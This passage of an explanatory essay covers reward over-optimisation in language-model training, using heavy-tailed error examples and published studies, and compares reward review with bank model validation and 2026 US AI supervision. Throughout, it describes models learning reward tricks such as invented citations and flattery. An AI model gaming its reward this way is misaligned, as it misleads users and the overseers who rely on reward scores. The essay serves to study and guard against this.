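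This changes if errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a reward measures the true value of 99% of answers exactly. The other 1% contain a trick, such as an impressive but invented citation, that earns a bonus larger than any difference in quality. The bonuses vary so widely that the answer with the largest bonus always gets the highest reward, whatever its quality.

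| Answers to choose from | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With 10 answers, the reward with rare errors is the better of the two, because nine times out of ten none of the answers contains the trick. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. With 1,000, at least one almost certainly does, and the highest-scoring answer is then no better than one picked at random. More generally, if the error has a power-law tail and the true value is normally distributed, the expected true value returns towards the average as the reward becomes extreme.

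A reviewer who read 50 random answers would probably prefer the reward with rare errors, because that reward would score nearly all of them correctly. Average accuracy is a reasonable test for a model that will score ordinary cases. For a reward, the reviewer also has to look at the highest-scoring answers, because training will make the model's output more like them.

### Why training goes further than selection

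The hospital's score ranks patients without changing the share of the population whose bills are misleadingly high. Reinforcement learning, however, changes how often a model gives each kind of answer, including answers whose rewards are misleadingly high.

Developers commonly limit this with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty is

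$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, a trick appears in 1% of answers, and answers that use it score 5 points higher than all others. Training that reaches the optimum would multiply the trick's odds by $e^5$, or about 148, so it would appear in 60% of answers. A trick that appears in one answer in a million and scores 14 points higher would end up in 55%. A reviewer reading a sample of the original model's answers would almost certainly miss it. Training can reinforce the trick only if it appears in an answer generated during training, but a long run generates so many answers that this could happen.

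Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting fresh human judgements at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a "gold" judge in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold score. As a measure of distance from the original model, they used $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed

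$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty above). The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls, while the reward used in training can go on rising. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or reduced the fall. The gold judge was itself a model and may have had faults that people don't share, so the formula describes a controlled experiment and can't tell a developer when to stop training a commercial chatbot.

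DeepSeek later reported the same pattern in a real project. The version of its paper published in *Nature* in 2025 shows a reward model's scores rising during training while performance on programming contest problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning. A bank validator would rarely need to limit the length of training in this way.

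Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an extremely high reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this. With independent, light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty can keep increasing true value. They also searched for extreme scores in some open reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed failure is not inevitable.

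A pass-or-fail test of code can't produce an enormous score, so its errors aren't heavy-tailed. But training will still strongly favour shortcuts on tasks that are too hard for the model to do properly.

A reviewer of rewards therefore has to keep checking while the model trains. In the health example, doctors might check 400 answers at regular intervals, and the company might agree in advance to stop training if the reward rises while accuracy falls. A sample of that size would usually reveal a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70% between two checks but would often miss a drop to 77%. The reviewer should add the highest-scoring answers to each random sample, since exploitation is likely to appear there first.

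### Lenders and borrowers react too

Credit labels also change behaviour, as when the British lender's examiners avoided early defaults at the expense of profit. This is a good reason to doubt that risk models describe a fixed population. Bank regulation can therefore teach us about incentives. The EBA asked how banks might exploit its limit on restructuring losses, and a reviewer of rewards should start by asking how an AI system might exploit the reward.

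Training still puts more pressure on a definition than lending does. A bank may try a few new kinds of concession in a year, and its staff must weigh the law and the bank's reputation as well as the default count. If a developer trains on 10,000 prompts and generates 16 answers to each, the model makes 160,000 attempts in one pass, and the training method directly strengthens whatever scored well. Other rewards can restrain the model, as OpenAI's primary reward had restrained flattery, so the difference is one of degree. Even so, a flaw that a bank could tolerate for years might dominate a model's behaviour within one training run.

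### Later outcomes, many uses and no legal definition

Outcomes analysis carries over best to answers that someone can eventually verify, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or software that people go on using. A lender that doubts its 60-day label can wait and see who repays, but much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way. If a woman leaves her job on a chatbot's advice and is unhappy a year later, she might have been unhappier if she had stayed. The developer would also rarely learn how she fared.

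For other answers, the nearest substitute is a slower, better-informed judgement. The company could ask doctors to spend 30 minutes on an answer that a rater had judged in two minutes. The doctors' opinion is still a proxy, so this tests whether the reward reflects what an informed person would approve of, not whether the answer helped.

A credit score has only a few uses, and a validator can ask which decisions depend on it. But a single reward may shape a model that writes poems, advises on medicines and runs software. A reward that favors agreeable answers may suit poems but be dangerous in advice about medicines. The developer can write down a purpose for each important use and test the reward separately on each, but some uses will appear only after release.

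Finally, no law defines a helpful answer the way Article 178 defines default. A reviewer of rewards is therefore freer than a European bank validator to recommend a different target. But she can't appeal to an official definition when managers disagree with her, and two companies can report success on "helpfulness" while measuring different things.

### What American bank regulators have done about generative AI

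The Federal Reserve and other agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from their April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI can take actions, such as making a payment, as well as produce text. In the footnote that sets out this exclusion, the agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to decide what controls such systems need. The guidance's principles still apply to other AI models, such as a credit score built with machine learning.

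The OCC said at the time that the agencies planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The agencies were still planning the request in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Examiners were meanwhile using existing rules, including those on model risk, to question banks about AI. The FDIC did publish a request for comment, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes its subject as examinations of banks' information technology. The request covered AI threats along with subjects such as ransomware and software patches.

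The OCC went further on 4 November 2026, when its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) covers uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It does not bind banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and state bank supervisors issued their own framework for examiners in September.

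The OCC's document includes several of the practices discussed above. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may write down what a system is and isn't designed to do, both before deployment and after a material change. The law firm also reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive", although banks may adapt them to systems that change often or can give different outputs for the same input.

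*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, in National Law Review, reports that the OCC is firmest about human reviewers. They need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt what a system does, and clicking a button to approve it may not count as oversight. The OCC also warns that a system can run normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions. Similarly, a model can predict its label accurately but still serve its purpose badly.

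But the framework is about how banks use AI, and most banks buy their systems from companies that chose the rewards long before. Examiners' questions have a similar focus. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) listed their topics as limits on AI agents, human involvement in key decisions, records of what agents do, and ways to shut them down. A bank could answer all of these questions well without knowing whether its customer service agent had been rewarded for solving problems or for ending calls with a satisfied customer.

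### Should AI developers copy the banks?

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, favours building on bank supervision. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners can already use their tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even without new federal rules. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks still have to manage the risks of systems the April guidance leaves out. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of keeping agentic AI outside their guidance.

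These arguments are about AI inside banks, but the GPT-4o update is a reason to extend them to AI developers. A validator with a bank reviewer's standing could have demanded a written answer to the expert testers' unease before the launch, and wouldn't have needed a new theory of rewards to do so.

Doubters can cite the OCC, which, according to Steptoe, thinks that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates or prompts. The problem is greater for a reward used in training, because its purpose is to change behaviour. Approving the reward before training could therefore reassure people about a model that nobody has yet seen.

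Banks' record on targets is another reason to be cautious about copying their validation practices. American guidance does not call for a review of how a lender defined default, and outside researchers, rather than internal validators, exposed both the British lender's bonus and the hospital cost model. A laboratory that copied bank validation exactly could thoroughly back-test its reward model against raters' choices without reviewing whether those choices were worth predicting.

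Another approach is the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes up the idea for an earlier stage of development. The main difference from ordinary validation is that the developer must argue that the system is safe, whereas a validator may have to show that something is wrong.

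That burden of proof would suit rewards, because a reviewer can't list every trick a model might learn in training. A developer could explain what the reward leaves out, how people tried to exploit it, which independent measure the company will watch, and what result would make it stop the run. A reviewer would still need the power to reject the developer's case. Otherwise, a company could write a persuasive document about a reward it had already decided to use.

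Banks that buy AI systems could press for some of this without waiting for a new rule. In its guidance on vendor products, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to understand a model's conceptual soundness, design and development data, though it accepts that vendors may keep some details secret. Those principles don't formally cover chatbots, but a bank could still ask the developer what it rewarded, who supplied the ratings and which independent outcomes it checked. The bank could also make notice of any major change a condition of the contract. The developer could answer these questions without revealing its code. If it didn't answer, the bank would at least know that it had to test the system against its own customers' outcomes.
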